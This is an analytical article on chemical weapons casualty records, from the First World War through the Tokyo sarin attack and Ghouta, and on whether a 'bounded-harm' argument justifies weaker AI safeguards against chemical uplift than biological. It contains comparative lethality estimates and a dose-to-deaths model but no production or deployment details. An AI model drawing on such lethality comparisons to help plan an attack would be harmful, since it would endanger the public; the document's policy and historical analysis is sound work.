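# Casualties in chemical weapons attacks, and whether limited harm justifies less AI precaution

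## Chemical attacks, casualty counts and the argument at issue

A chemical weapon is a chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity. Armies first used such weapons on a large scale in the First World War. Iraq used them against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and sarin and chlorine killed civilians in the Syrian civil war. The reported number of victims in each case depends a good deal on who counted them and how.

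Those numbers now matter to developers of advanced AI models as well. These companies test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, and they have to decide how much protection each kind of weapon calls for. One argument in AI safety is that chemical weapons call for less than contagious biological ones, because a poison cloud thins out and a poisoned person does not start an epidemic. Whether the casualty record of chemical weapons justifies weaker AI safeguards for them depends partly on which deaths belong in the record and how reliable the totals are.

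### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, defines them by purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity held fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

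Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends largely on the purpose it is used for. Chlorine at a waterworks is an industrial chemical, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion and applies it even to chemicals that appear on none of the treaty's lists. Under this test, a casualty record includes attacks with toxic industrial chemicals, which are poisonous substances made for civilian use, but excludes factory accidents, however many people they kill.

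The main classes of chemical agent harm the body in different ways. Choking agents such as chlorine injure the lungs, which then fill with fluid. Blister agents such as mustard gas burn the skin, eyes and airways. Nerve agents such as sarin disable the enzyme that switches off nerve signals, and a high dose can paralyse the muscles that drive breathing. Blood agents such as cyanide compounds stop cells from using oxygen. Riot control agents such as tear gas irritate the eyes, skin and airways for a short time. Police may use them, but they count as chemical weapons if an army uses them as a method of warfare.

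A casualty is anyone killed or injured, so how to read a casualty total depends partly on the class of agent. The OPCW notes that blister agents cause many casualties but that deaths make up a small share of them. Casualties and deaths therefore need to be reported separately.

### Counting casualties

Armies count gas casualties from medical returns, the reports that aid posts and hospitals send up the chain of command, which cover only soldiers who reached a doctor. British figures for the first German gas attacks of 1915 leave out men who died of gas on the battlefield, men taken prisoner, and lightly gassed men who went straight back to their units from a field ambulance. The French army kept full gas statistics only from January 1918, so its numbers for earlier years are estimates. If a soldier had both a shell wound and gas poisoning, a clerk could record the case under either heading.

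In a city, the nearest equivalent is hospital attendance. Hospitals and clinics in Tokyo saw 5,510 patients, according to *The “Worried Well” Response to CBRN Events* (Stone, 2007), a US Air Force study. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Doctors classed 17 as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderate, which leaves more than 4,400 with mild symptoms or none.

Many writers call most of that remainder the "worried well", meaning people who seek care out of fear after little or no exposure. The US emergency management agency, FEMA, describes Tokyo's medical facilities as overwhelmed with patients at little to no risk of illness. Estimates Stone gathered put the unaffected share at roughly 74 to 85 per cent. Stone distrusts them with some reason, since two rest on reports Stone could not obtain, and some researchers appear to have counted everyone who was not admitted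 to hospital as unaffected. One commuter arrived vomiting and with trouble seeing. Doctors diagnosed a cold, but the commuter still had eye problems more than a decade later. Subtracting 85 per cent would exclude people like this commuter, although the full count of 5,510 does include some people who were not exposed to sarin.

Attendance figures can also understate the number of victims. In Aum's 1994 attack on the town of Matsumoto, by Stone's figures, hospitals admitted 58 people, outpatient clinics saw 253, and another 277 had symptoms but never sought care. Counting only hospital and clinic patients would have missed nearly half of the surviving victims, and counting only hospital admissions would have missed about nine in ten.

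Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020), in *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, cite 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports to the Tokyo police. Their figure of 6,213 survivors equals the number of reports minus the 13 deaths. The familiar "more than 6,000 injured" therefore looks like a count of people who filed a report, and doctors may not have found all of them to be poisoned.

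Death tolls are more reliable, but they depend on when the count is made, because a count that ends in the first week misses anyone who dies of their injuries years later. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a systematic review, reports only four deaths in Tokyo on the day of the attack, using data from three hospitals and one station. The Japan Times (2025) gave the toll as 14 by the thirtieth anniversary. Older accounts of the Matsumoto attack report seven deaths, and Sugiyama and colleagues report eight.

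Where hospitals and police have broken down, relatives and activists often compile lists of the dead by name. Outsiders can use the names, ages and home towns to check for duplicates and for people who turn up alive, so such a list is better evidence than a round number. It will still miss families who died together and left nobody to report them, displaced people no neighbour recognised, and bodies buried before anyone identified them. It may also include people killed by shelling on the same day.

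Conditions were like this after the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta*, a 2026 study of survivors, describes limited formal emergency systems, with residents and volunteers carrying victims to overwhelmed field hospitals. Few records are made in such conditions. One medical team resorted to estimating casualties from YouTube footage and arrived at 130, but this method can count only people who were filmed.

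Surveys can reach people who are not on any register. In 1988 three doctors working for Physicians for Human Rights (PHR) used interviews and medical examinations to check accounts of Iraqi gas attacks on Kurds, as PHR's *Iraq* describes. They published their method in *The use of chemical weapons* (Hu, Cook-Deegan and Shukri, 1989), which advises investigators to design a survey so that they can test the answers for consistency, and to draw conclusions about the agent only if the testimony passes that test. This guards against confused or invented accounts, but less well against witnesses who have talked to one another.

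Late harm is harder still to measure. Sugiyama and colleagues received answers from 747 people, 12 per cent of the Tokyo attack's survivors, and survivors who still feel ill may be more likely to reply. A comparison group helps readers avoid attributing all reported distress to an attack. *Long-term effects of sulfur mustard on civilians’ mental health* reports on Sardasht, an Iranian town, 20 years after mustard gas hit it. Exposed civilians averaged 1.31 on a scale of psychological distress, and the comparison group averaged 1.16.

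Governments also issue estimates, and they have an interest in the result. An attacker gains from a low number or a different culprit, while the side under attack may gain from a high number. Governments can also make mistakes without intending to deceive. After the gassing of Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, in 1988, US officials alleged that Iran had used a cyanide compound there. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* suggests that the allegation may have rested on conjecture. A US Defense Intelligence Agency update attributed most of the casualties to cyanogen chloride, adding that Iraq had never used it and that Iran had shown interest in it. This inference from what each side supposedly had in its arsenal is weak evidence about what killed the people of Halabja.

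### Release, campaign and war

A casualty total also depends on whether it covers a single release, a campaign or a whole war. A single release is one attack at one place and time. The Tokyo attack counts as one, although Aum struck several trains that morning. A campaign is a series of releases by the same side, such as Iraq's gas attacks during the Anfal, its assault on the Kurds in 1987 and 1988. A whole-war total adds up the casualties from every release by every side, sometimes over years.

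The distinction matters because of the casualty ceiling, the limit on victims set by how much agent an attacker releases, how it dilutes and how many people it reaches. Suppose these factors cap the casualties of any one release at *C*. Then *n* releases can cause up to *n* × *C* casualties, and the total is limited only if something limits *n*. For example, a hypothetical cap of 1,000 casualties per release would still allow 100,000 in a campaign of 100 releases. Supplies, enemy action and police work might limit the number of releases, but dilution does not.

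Small groups can also attack more than once. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders (1999) counts the Tokyo attack as Aum's third indiscriminate release of sarin within a year.

People also make the opposite mistake of reading a war's total casualties as if they described a single attack. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, write that chemical weapons caused "millions of casualties in both world wars". This total combines a vast number of releases and does not separate the dead from the injured, so it gives little idea of what one attack by a few people could do.

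### Uplift, thresholds and the precaution bar

Much dangerous chemistry is already in libraries and on the internet, so what a model knows is a poor measure of the danger it adds. Developers instead try to measure uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than with other available tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial at Amazon. Some non-experts wrote attack plans with an ordinary search engine, others used an AI model, and a third group started without the model and then revised their plans with its help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and it did not directly test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

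A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers or tighter limits on who may use the model. Gupta and colleagues interpret most developers' frameworks as setting this threshold at a model that gives non-experts expert-level instruction, substantially increases what they could do without it, and does so reliably enough for them to produce a usable weapon.

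Gupta and colleagues limited their trial to scenarios intended to cause 100 or more casualties, whether the weapon was chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The Tokyo attack meets that threshold ten times over if casualties include the 1,038 patients in moderate condition or worse, but it falls far short if only deaths are counted.

The precaution bar is how strong the evidence of danger must be before safeguards apply, and how strict those safeguards are. A lower bar means fewer or weaker safeguards, so a developer usually needs more evidence before acting. For example, a cautious developer might restrict a model because its tests could not rule out uplift, while a developer with a lower bar might wait for a trial to confirm uplift, or use a lighter filter. Chaudhry and Klein wanted strict treatment for chemistry, calling for explicit testing of general-purpose models for chemical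 weapons use and for restrictions on releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any system that people could use to discover dangerous toxins.

### The bounded-harm argument

Well before language models, Zanders complained that putting chemical weapons in one category with nuclear weapons blurs the assessment of what each can do, and that worst-case analysis makes little distinction between the possible and the likely. The bounded-harm argument also pulls a broad category apart, this time to separate chemical weapons from contagious biological ones. It has four premises and a conclusion:

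1. A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches. It dilutes as it spreads, and it does not multiply or pass from person to person as an infection does, so each release has a casualty ceiling.
2. A contagious biological agent multiplies in its victims and passes to others, so the amount released does not cap the number of casualties.
3. The worst harm that AI uplift could plausibly lead to is therefore much smaller for chemical weapons than for contagious biological weapons.
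4. Safeguards have costs, such as refusals of legitimate chemistry questions, and developers should set the precaution bar by the worst plausible harm.

Conclusion: AI developers may set a lower precaution bar for help with chemical weapons than for help with contagious biological weapons.

The argument depends heavily on the word "contagious", which separates harm that spreads by infection from harm that does not. This distinction differs from the legal one between chemical and biological weapons. Anthrax is a biological weapon, but it does not ordinarily spread from person to person. Both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover ricin, a toxin from the castor bean.

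## Why a chemical release has a casualty ceiling

The first premise of the bounded-harm argument is mostly a claim about physics, and the physics is correct. The amount of poison does not increase after a release. The cloud mixes with clean air as it travels, and some of the agent settles on the ground or breaks down. A victim's clothes may carry enough agent to injure a nurse, but that agent was part of the original release.

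This establishes that a ceiling exists but not how high it is. A ceiling of 50 deaths would support a very different policy from a ceiling of 50,000.

### From dose to deaths

Analysts estimate deaths from a toxic cloud by dividing the ground it crosses into small patches, working out the expected deaths in each patch, and adding them up:

*D* = Σ (*ρ* × *A* × *p*(*d*))

Here *D* is the expected number of deaths, and Σ means "add up over every patch the cloud reaches". The other terms are:

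- *ρ* is population density, the number of people per unit of area. The same cloud kills more people in a city than in open country, and nobody in an empty field.
- *A* is the area of the patch.
- *d* is the dose that people in the patch receive. For an inhaled agent this is roughly the concentration in the air multiplied by the time spent breathing it.
- *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person who receives that dose dies. It is close to zero at very low doses and rises towards one. It can't go above one, so a person who receives many times a fatal dose still counts as one death.

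In a hypothetical town with 100 people in every block, a cloud covers two blocks where the probability of death is 0.5, five where it is 0.1, and twenty where it is 0.01. The expected deaths are 100 in the first group, 50 in the second and 20 in the third, or 170 in all. The cloud reaches 2,700 people, but 2,000 of them are in the outer twenty blocks, where dilution has made the air much less deadly.

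Protection reduces casualties by lowering the dose, but it may lower it less than expected. Fetter (1991), in *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article on what different warheads could do to a city, notes that people who shut themselves indoors for several hours can receive nearly the same total dose as people outside, because the agent leaks in more slowly but also lingers. Staying indoors helps much more if people air the building as soon as the cloud has passed, so someone has to tell them when it is safe.

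*D* is also an average, and the toll of a single event can differ greatly from it. Fetter illustrates this with conventional missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The expected toll was about 0.7 deaths per missile that landed in Tel Aviv. Eleven impacts in Israel killed one person directly, while one hit on an American barracks killed dozens of soldiers. One attack that does little harm is therefore weak evidence of a low ceiling.

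### Why the ceiling rises with the amount released

If everything else stays the same, doubling the amount released doubles the dose in every patch. This adds few deaths close to the source, where most people would have died anyway, but further out it gives a dangerous dose to some people who would have survived. The usual rule of thumb is that deaths rise roughly in proportion to the amount released.

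The ceiling itself can be put more exactly. Suppose that the probability of death never exceeds some constant *k* times the dose, which holds for the usual S-shaped dose curves if *k* is large enough. Then:

*D* ≤ *k* × *ρ*max × *T*

*ρ*max is the highest population density in the cloud's path, and *T* is the dose multiplied by the area, added up over all the ground the cloud reaches. *T* is proportional to the amount released, and it is finite because the agent settles and breaks down. So there is always a limit on deaths, and it rises in proportion to the amount released.

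Deaths from a chemical release rise roughly in proportion to the amount of agent, so chemical weapons have no single casualty ceiling. If one unit of an imaginary agent kills 50 people in a given town, ten units would kill about 500 and a hundred units about 5,000, until the cloud has reached everyone it can. A small group with a small quantity may face a low ceiling, but an industrial quantity can kill thousands, as the accidental gas leak at Bhopal in India did in 1984. Deaths per unit also depend on the attacker's competence, and *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) says that AI can enable more sophisticated weapons capabilities.

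### How contagion changes the arithmetic

Suppose that ten people catch a disease and each of them infects two others. If every new case also infects two people, the first generation of spread has 20 new cases, the second has 40, and the tenth has 10,240. In general, *N* initial infections produce *N* × *R*^*g* new cases in generation *g*, where *R* is the average number of people each case infects.

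The initial number of infections matters much less in an outbreak than the amount of agent does in a chemical attack. Starting with 20 infections instead of 10 would double the tenth generation to 20,480, but the original outbreak would reach that number just one generation later. To double the casualties from a chemical release, someone has to supply twice as much agent.

Real epidemics eventually stop doubling. *R* falls as people recover with immunity, get vaccinated or keep away from each other, and the number of people who can still catch the disease sets a final limit. If *R* is below one, the number of people first infected also limits the outbreak. With *R* at 0.5, ten infections lead to about 20 cases in total, including the original ten. A disease that passes between people only occasionally therefore behaves more like a poison than like pandemic influenza. This is a reason to especially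 fear agents that spread efficiently. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes only a few biological agents as communicable.

Chemical and biological attacks also differ in speed. Poisoning is usually obvious at once, so rescuers know that something has happened but have little time to prevent deaths. GAO notes that nobody may recognise a biological release for several days, by which time victims may be miles away. But each generation of an epidemic takes time, and health authorities can use that time to respond once they know about the outbreak.

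### The estimates of 1991 and 1993

Fetter quantified the comparison by modelling one missile aimed at a large, sparsely populated city, first with no civil defence and then with effective civil defence, such as warnings, gas masks and medical treatment.

| Warhead | Deaths without civil defence | Deaths with civil defence |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional explosive | 5 | 2 |
| Chemical (nerve agent) | 200–3,000 | 20–300 |
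| Biological (anthrax) | 20,000–80,000 | 2,000–8,000 |
| Nuclear (small) | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The highest estimate of chemical deaths without civil defence is fifteen times the lowest. Fetter attributes the difference to weather and to variation in how the agent disperses. These determine how large an area receives a fatal dose, and so how many people die. Fetter writes that a densely populated city could see up to ten times as many casualties, which would raise the highest estimate to about 30,000 deaths.

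The second column relies on Fetter's assumption that civil defence would cut chemical and biological deaths tenfold. Fetter based the chemical figure on a US Army estimate for soldiers who carried masks and had trained for gas attacks. It held that 4 to 8 per cent of those who would have died without masks would still die, through late masking, leaks and similar failures. Fetter expected civilians to make many more mistakes, so even the best programme seemed unlikely to reduce deaths much below a tenth of the number without civil defence. A city without masks or drills belongs in or near the first column.

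The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, made a similar comparison in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), assuming that nobody had protection. Its lowest estimate for a sarin attack was 60 to 200 deaths and its highest was 3,000 to 8,000, depending on scale, method and weather. Its estimates for anthrax, in scenarios matching the larger sarin attacks, ranged from 130,000 to 3 million deaths. It estimated 23,000 to 80,000 deaths from an atomic bomb of roughly Hiroshima size and 570,000 to 1.9 million from a hydrogen bomb.

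The office called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". It drew each lethal area so that the number of people who survived inside the line would roughly equal the number who died outside it. It then multiplied the area by a density of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre, so even a single scenario has a wide range of estimated deaths.

That multiplication does not work for sarin. *Comparing Lethal Areas of Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons*, a summary from the Washington think tank Brookings, restates two of the office's scenarios. Anthrax covers 140 square kilometres and kills 420,000 to 1.4 million people, as the method implies. Sarin covers 0.8 square kilometres and kills 400 to 800, but the same population densities would give 2,400 to 8,000 deaths. Either the area or the death toll seems to be wrong, by up to a factor of ten.

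The death toll is more likely to be the mistake. Fetter's lowest estimate for unprotected people, 200 deaths, equals the top of the office's range for a comparable attack in moderate conditions. If the office's other sarin estimates contain the same error, its highest would rise from thousands of deaths to tens of thousands and overlap with its estimate for the atomic bomb. Anthrax would still be more than a hundred times deadlier than sarin in the pair of estimates that Brookings restates. The gap between anthrax and sarin therefore seems much more reliable than the absolute number of sarin deaths.

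The two studies are also less independent than they appear, because Fetter was one of the reviewers of the 1993 report and both studies relied on models of how a cloud disperses. Their broad agreement adds some confidence, but less than it would if they were fully independent.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, against people with good protection, chemical weapons would be less lethal than conventional explosives, and doubted whether "mass destruction" was the right label for them. Fetter, by contrast, calculated that civil defence would have to prevent about 99 per cent of chemical deaths just to reduce them to the number explosives would cause, and thought this extremely unlikely. The office's conclusion seems more plausible for trained troops than for a city, where few people would have a mask within reach.

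Macfarlane (2005) put the limit at a few thousand deaths from a chemical attack in ideal conditions, which is lower than the upper figures in either study. This is a reasonable summary of Fetter's main table, but it is too firm as a general ceiling because Fetter's own adjustment for a crowded city exceeds it.

### Anthrax has a ceiling too

Because anthrax isn't contagious, an anthrax release follows the same casualty relation as a chemical one, but with a different *p*(*d*). Anthrax bacteria multiply inside the body, so a quantity far too small to poison anyone can grow into a fatal infection. An extremely dilute cloud can therefore still kill, which makes the lethal area much larger.

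Anthrax also lasts longer than chemical agents. Fetter wrote that the most persistent chemical agents might endanger large numbers of people for up to a few weeks, whereas anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades. Gruinard, a Scottish island used for anthrax tests in the Second World War, was not declared safe until 1988, after a clean-up. But antibiotics can save people exposed to anthrax if they take them before symptoms appear. Fetter doubted that a large city would have enough antibiotics, or enough staff to give them in the day or two available.

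Anthrax is a difficult case for the bounded-harm argument. It isn't contagious, so its harm also has a ceiling, but by the 1993 estimates that ceiling could be over a million deaths. A developer who relaxed safeguards for every agent with a casualty ceiling would have to relax them for anthrax. To avoid this, the argument has to rely on how high the ceiling is, as well as on the absence of contagion, and the height has to come from uncertain estimates like Fetter's.

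### What governments plan for

Government planners need a scenario of a definite size, and their numbers do not follow the order of the academic comparisons. In the mid-2000s the US government drew up fifteen emergency scenarios to give federal, state and local agencies a common set of situations to prepare for. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) lists the projected consequences, taken from Bea's 2005 report to Congress, *The National Preparedness System*.

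| Scenario | Projected deaths | Projected injured or in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attack | 17,500 | 100,000 |
| Nerve agent attack | 6,000 | 350 |
| Other toxic industrial chemicals | 350 | 1,000 |
| Blister agent attack | 150 | 70,000 |
| Anthrax attack | 13,000 deaths and injuries combined | Included in the combined figure |
| Plague attack | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Natural influenza pandemic | 87,000 | 300,000 |

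Of the attacks for which the list gives a separate death figure, the deadliest is a chemical one, the chlorine scenario. It has seven times as many deaths as the plague scenario, although the planners chose a form of plague that spreads between people. Its death toll is also higher than the anthrax scenario's figure for deaths and injuries combined.

This doesn't refute Fetter or the Office of Technology Assessment, because the scenarios are of different sizes. The chlorine scenario assumes a large industrial quantity, which raises the ceiling. The plague scenario has fewer than 10,000 victims, which implies an outbreak that stops fairly early. The planners also didn't set out to find the worst case for each weapon. The list gives mostly single figures, without ranges or stated assumptions about protection. It is better evidence of what officials thought worth preparing for than of how the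 weapons rank.

The list shows that contagion makes a catastrophe possible but not certain. A contagious attack that health authorities contain can kill fewer people than a very large chemical attack. But the bounded-harm argument compares the worst plausible outcomes, and for a contagious agent that outcome is closer to the death toll in the pandemic row, or well above it.

Current British planning is closer to this worst-case comparison. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In its pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. In a pandemic scenario from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates UK emergency planning, 2.5 per cent of cases are fatal. Together, these assumptions imply about 860,000 deaths in a country of about 69 million people.

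The same department has not published a comparable figure for a chemical attack. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* says a toxic release could cause "potentially large numbers" of casualties and deaths. It uses "catastrophic" only for the larger biological scenario and a nuclear event.

The official scoring system doesn't show most of this difference. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the top band for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so an attack that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills 860,000 get the same score for deaths. Larger-scale CBRN attacks and a pandemic also both receive the highest overall impact score, five out of five, while an accidental large release from a chemical site gets three. The overall score covers economic damage, security and other effects as well as deaths.

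## The First World War

The 1991 and 1993 estimates are for hypothetical attacks, but industrial states carried out real ones for more than three years during the First World War. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) gives the usual total of more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. The true numbers are probably lower, because much of the total depends on Russian figures that don't fit the surviving records of attacks on Russian troops.

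### From chlorine to mustard gas

The first gas attacks used tear gas. In January 1915 German troops fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops near Bolimów, west of Warsaw. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Gas Warfare History* (2013) calls this the first massive use of gas in war, but the attack did little harm. Gas first killed large numbers of people on 22 April 1915 at Ypres, in Belgium, when German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks.

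Estimates of the dead on that first day run from under 1,000 to 5,000. Fitzgerald gives more than 1,000 killed and about 4,000 wounded. The historian Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, thinks an exact count is impossible but suggests 800 to 1,400 dead, and attributes the often repeated figure of 5,000 to Allied propaganda. The Germans captured the ground, so the French had little chance to count bodies, and the Germans reported finding few. Germany had a motive to play down the deaths, so its reports aren't conclusive. But 5,000 is roughly the sum of Fitzgerald's killed and wounded, so the figure could have come from an honest confusion of casualties with deaths. The lower estimates are much more plausible.

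Germany used chlorine nine more times in the month-long battle at Ypres. It also used the gas on the Eastern Front, where an attack near Bolimów on 31 May caused about 9,000 Russian casualties, including roughly 1,200 deaths. Gas sometimes harmed the side that released it. On one occasion it caused 1,450 German casualties, including 138 deaths. When Britain first used chlorine, at Loos in September 1915, more than 2,500 of its own soldiers went to hospital as gas cases and seven died. According to Jones, two-thirds of those in hospital were more terrified than badly injured, and nobody reported any German deaths from the gas.

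From late 1915 Germany released clouds of chlorine mixed with phosgene, a more poisonous choking agent. *Franco-British Responses to Chemical Warfare, 1915–8* (Zoghlami, 2021) gives British and French casualty returns for these attacks. An average attack on the British killed about 200 soldiers, and one on the French about 180. In three of the attacks on British lines, about 4 per cent of the troops involved became casualties and 0.73 per cent died. Armies later relied mainly on gas shells and on projectors, which threw drums of gas into the enemy's lines. German projector attacks killed an average of five soldiers when used against the British and 16 when used against the French.

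In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas. After the first bombardment, casualty clearing stations (field hospitals behind the front) admitted 2,143 British soldiers, of whom 95 died. Later that month German guns fired mustard gas into the French town of Armentières, where 86 civilians died. The largest numbers came in 1918. At one point Britain had about 30,000 men in hospital with mustard gas injuries, and in September and October it had up to 4,000 new cases a week. The historian Olivier Lepick, cited by Zoghlami, estimates that 1918 accounted for 61 per cent of all French gas casualties but only 46 per cent of French gas deaths.

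Writers disagree about which gas caused the most casualties. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online attributes most of them to phosgene, while Fitzgerald attributes more to mustard gas than to all the other agents combined. British records support Fitzgerald. Zoghlami calculates from them that mustard gas caused 88 per cent of British gas casualties and 67 per cent of British gas deaths.

| Attacks | Casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
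|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine at Ypres, 22 April 1915 | 4,800–5,400 | 800–1,400 | 17–26% |
| Chlorine at Bolimów, 31 May 1915 | 9,038 | 1,183 | 13% |
| 11 gas clouds on French troops, 1915–17 | 10,511 | 1,989 | 19% |
| 5 gas clouds on British troops, 1915–16 | 4,204 | 1,008 | 24% |
| First mustard gas bombardment, July 1917 | 2,143 | 95 | 4% |
| Mustard gas on civilians in Armentières, July 1917 | 675 | 86 | 13% |
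| 40 projector attacks on French troops, 1917–18 | 2,598 | 650 | 25% |
| 16 projector attacks on British troops, 1917–18 | 444 | 81 | 18% |

The Ypres row combines Jones's range for the dead with Fitzgerald's figure for the wounded. Zoghlami gives a total of 2,895 French projector casualties, but the dead and injured add up to 2,598, so somebody probably copied the digits in the wrong order.

### Where the 1.3 million comes from

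The standard total dates from the years between the wars, when officers of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service collected figures from each country. Gilchrist's *Comparative study of World War casualties from gas and other weapons* (1928) was one such collection, and Augustin Prentiss published a country-by-country table in *Chemicals in War* (1937). Later writers have often repeated these numbers, so agreement between modern books may only mean that they share a source. For example, a 2004 French account lists 182,000 gas casualties and 8,000 deaths for France, figures that Zoghlami thinks its author took from Gilchrist.

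The table below sets Prentiss's figures beside those in 1914-1918-online, which covers only the four countries whose data it considers dependable.

| Country | Casualties (Prentiss) | Deaths (Prentiss) | Share who died | Casualties (1914-1918-online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 475,000 | 56,000 | 12% | – |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 4.5% | 107,000 |
| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4.2% | 130,000 |
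| British Empire | 189,000 | 8,100 | 4.3% | 186,000 |
| Austria-Hungary | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% | – |
| United States | 73,000 | 1,500 | 2% | 73,000 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 4,600 | 7.7% | – |
| Others | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| Total | 1,297,000 | 91,000 | 7% | 496,000 |

The two totals differ by about 800,000 casualties. Russia accounts for 475,000 of these, or 59 per cent, and Austria-Hungary, Italy and the smaller armies for another 170,000. Nearly all the rest comes from Prentiss's higher figures for Germany and France. The two sources give similar figures for Britain and the United States, which kept good records for most of the time they were in the gas war.

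Russia accounts for an even larger share of the death toll, with 56,000 of Prentiss's 91,000 deaths. The Moscow Times repeats that figure and calls Russia the biggest victim of poison gas in the war. Russia could still be the biggest victim if its toll were much smaller, since Prentiss gives no other country more than 9,000 deaths.

The Russian numbers can be checked for the attack at Bolimów on 31 May 1915. Budko and Ivanovskii, in *Use of chemical war gases at the Russian-German front*, write that it severely poisoned 9,100 people and killed 6,000 of them. For *New Data on the First Gas-Balloon Attacks on the Eastern Front*, Postnikov (2020) found the report of the army's medical chief in the Russian military archive. It lists 8,932 men gassed, of whom 1,101 had died at their positions by 2 June. A Russian history published in 1935 gives 9,038 and 1,183. Postnikov thinks these figures include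 one more day of deaths and late-appearing cases.

The archive count could be too low, because it stops two days after the attack, when about 7,800 men had gone to hospitals and aid stations. But for the toll to reach 6,000, more than 60 per cent of those men would have had to die later. British doctors who studied the German gas clouds of 1915 and 1916 found that most deaths came in the first 24 hours and only a few after the third day. The toll may therefore have been somewhat above 1,200, but a figure of 6,000 is not believable.

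The same attack, at Bolimów, casts doubt on the Russian total of 475,000 casualties for the war, which would require more than fifty attacks as bad as this one. Germany is known to have made at least ten cylinder attacks on that front over the following eighteen months, and gas shelling would have caused further casualties. Postnikov found five gas attacks from the summer of 1915 that the 1935 history leaves out, so Russian records also miss some victims, but five or even ten missing attacks would not account for the difference. The death rate of 12 per cent in Prentiss's table is plausible, since about 13 per cent of the casualties at Bolimów died.

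Jones gives a much lower estimate of about 18,000 gas deaths for the whole war, which seems too low. Official British figures and Lepick's estimate for France come to about 12,200 deaths, and Fitzgerald puts American deaths at about 1,500. Jones's total would then leave little more than 4,000 for Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia together, and Russia lost more than 1,100 men in a single attack. Prentiss's table has about 35,000 deaths excluding Russia's. The evidence best supports a death toll in the tens of thousands, with 90,000 towards the top of the plausible range, and between half a million and 1.3 million casualties.

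Repetition can also change what a number refers to. *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans* attributes more than 90,000 deaths in the war to mustard gas alone. That is the standard toll for all gases used by all armies, including deaths from chlorine and phosgene before mustard gas came into use.

### How many gas casualties died

*The Use of Poison Gases in the First World War* gives Britain's official figures as 180,983 soldiers gassed and 6,062 deaths, a death rate of 3.3 per cent. Many writers consider these figures too low, partly because the army did not record its battlefield gas deaths in the first attacks. For France, Lepick estimates 130,000 casualties and 6,100 deaths, a rate of 4.7 per cent. Higher figures of 182,000 casualties and 8,000 deaths give a rate of 4.4 per cent, so the two sets of French figures differ more in their totals than in their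 death rates.

American gas casualties had the lowest death rate. *Poison Gas One of Most Humane Weapons of War*, a newspaper report of a study by the US Army's Surgeon General, attributes 27.3 per cent of American battle casualties to gas. Only 1.87 per cent of the gas casualties died, compared with 23.1 per cent of soldiers hit by shells or bullets. The Surgeon General concluded that gas was among the most humane weapons of war because it put men out of action but most of them recovered.

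This conclusion depends heavily on when the Americans fought. They entered the fighting late, with masks, when mustard gas was causing most of the gas casualties. In the gas clouds of 1915 to 1917, 19 per cent of French and 24 per cent of British casualties died, close to the rate for Americans hit by shells and bullets in 1918. Timing also partly explains the differences between countries, since Russia faced its worst attacks early and with poor protection.

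Mild and mistaken cases also lower the death rate, because they add casualties without adding deaths. Doctors often could not tell real poisoning from "gas fright". Fitzgerald describes a platoon of American machine gunners who became convinced in 1918 that gas had contaminated their food. They reached the aid station bent over with stomach pains, and some had vomited. Doctors gave them bicarbonate of soda, rest and reassurance, and they went back to the front.

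In two months of fighting in late summer and autumn 1918, the French army recorded 31,024 gas casualties, of whom 968 (3.1 per cent) died. Zoghlami's breakdown implies that about three in five of these men also had a bullet or shell wound. The records do not show which injury came first, and some of the 968 would probably have died without any gas.

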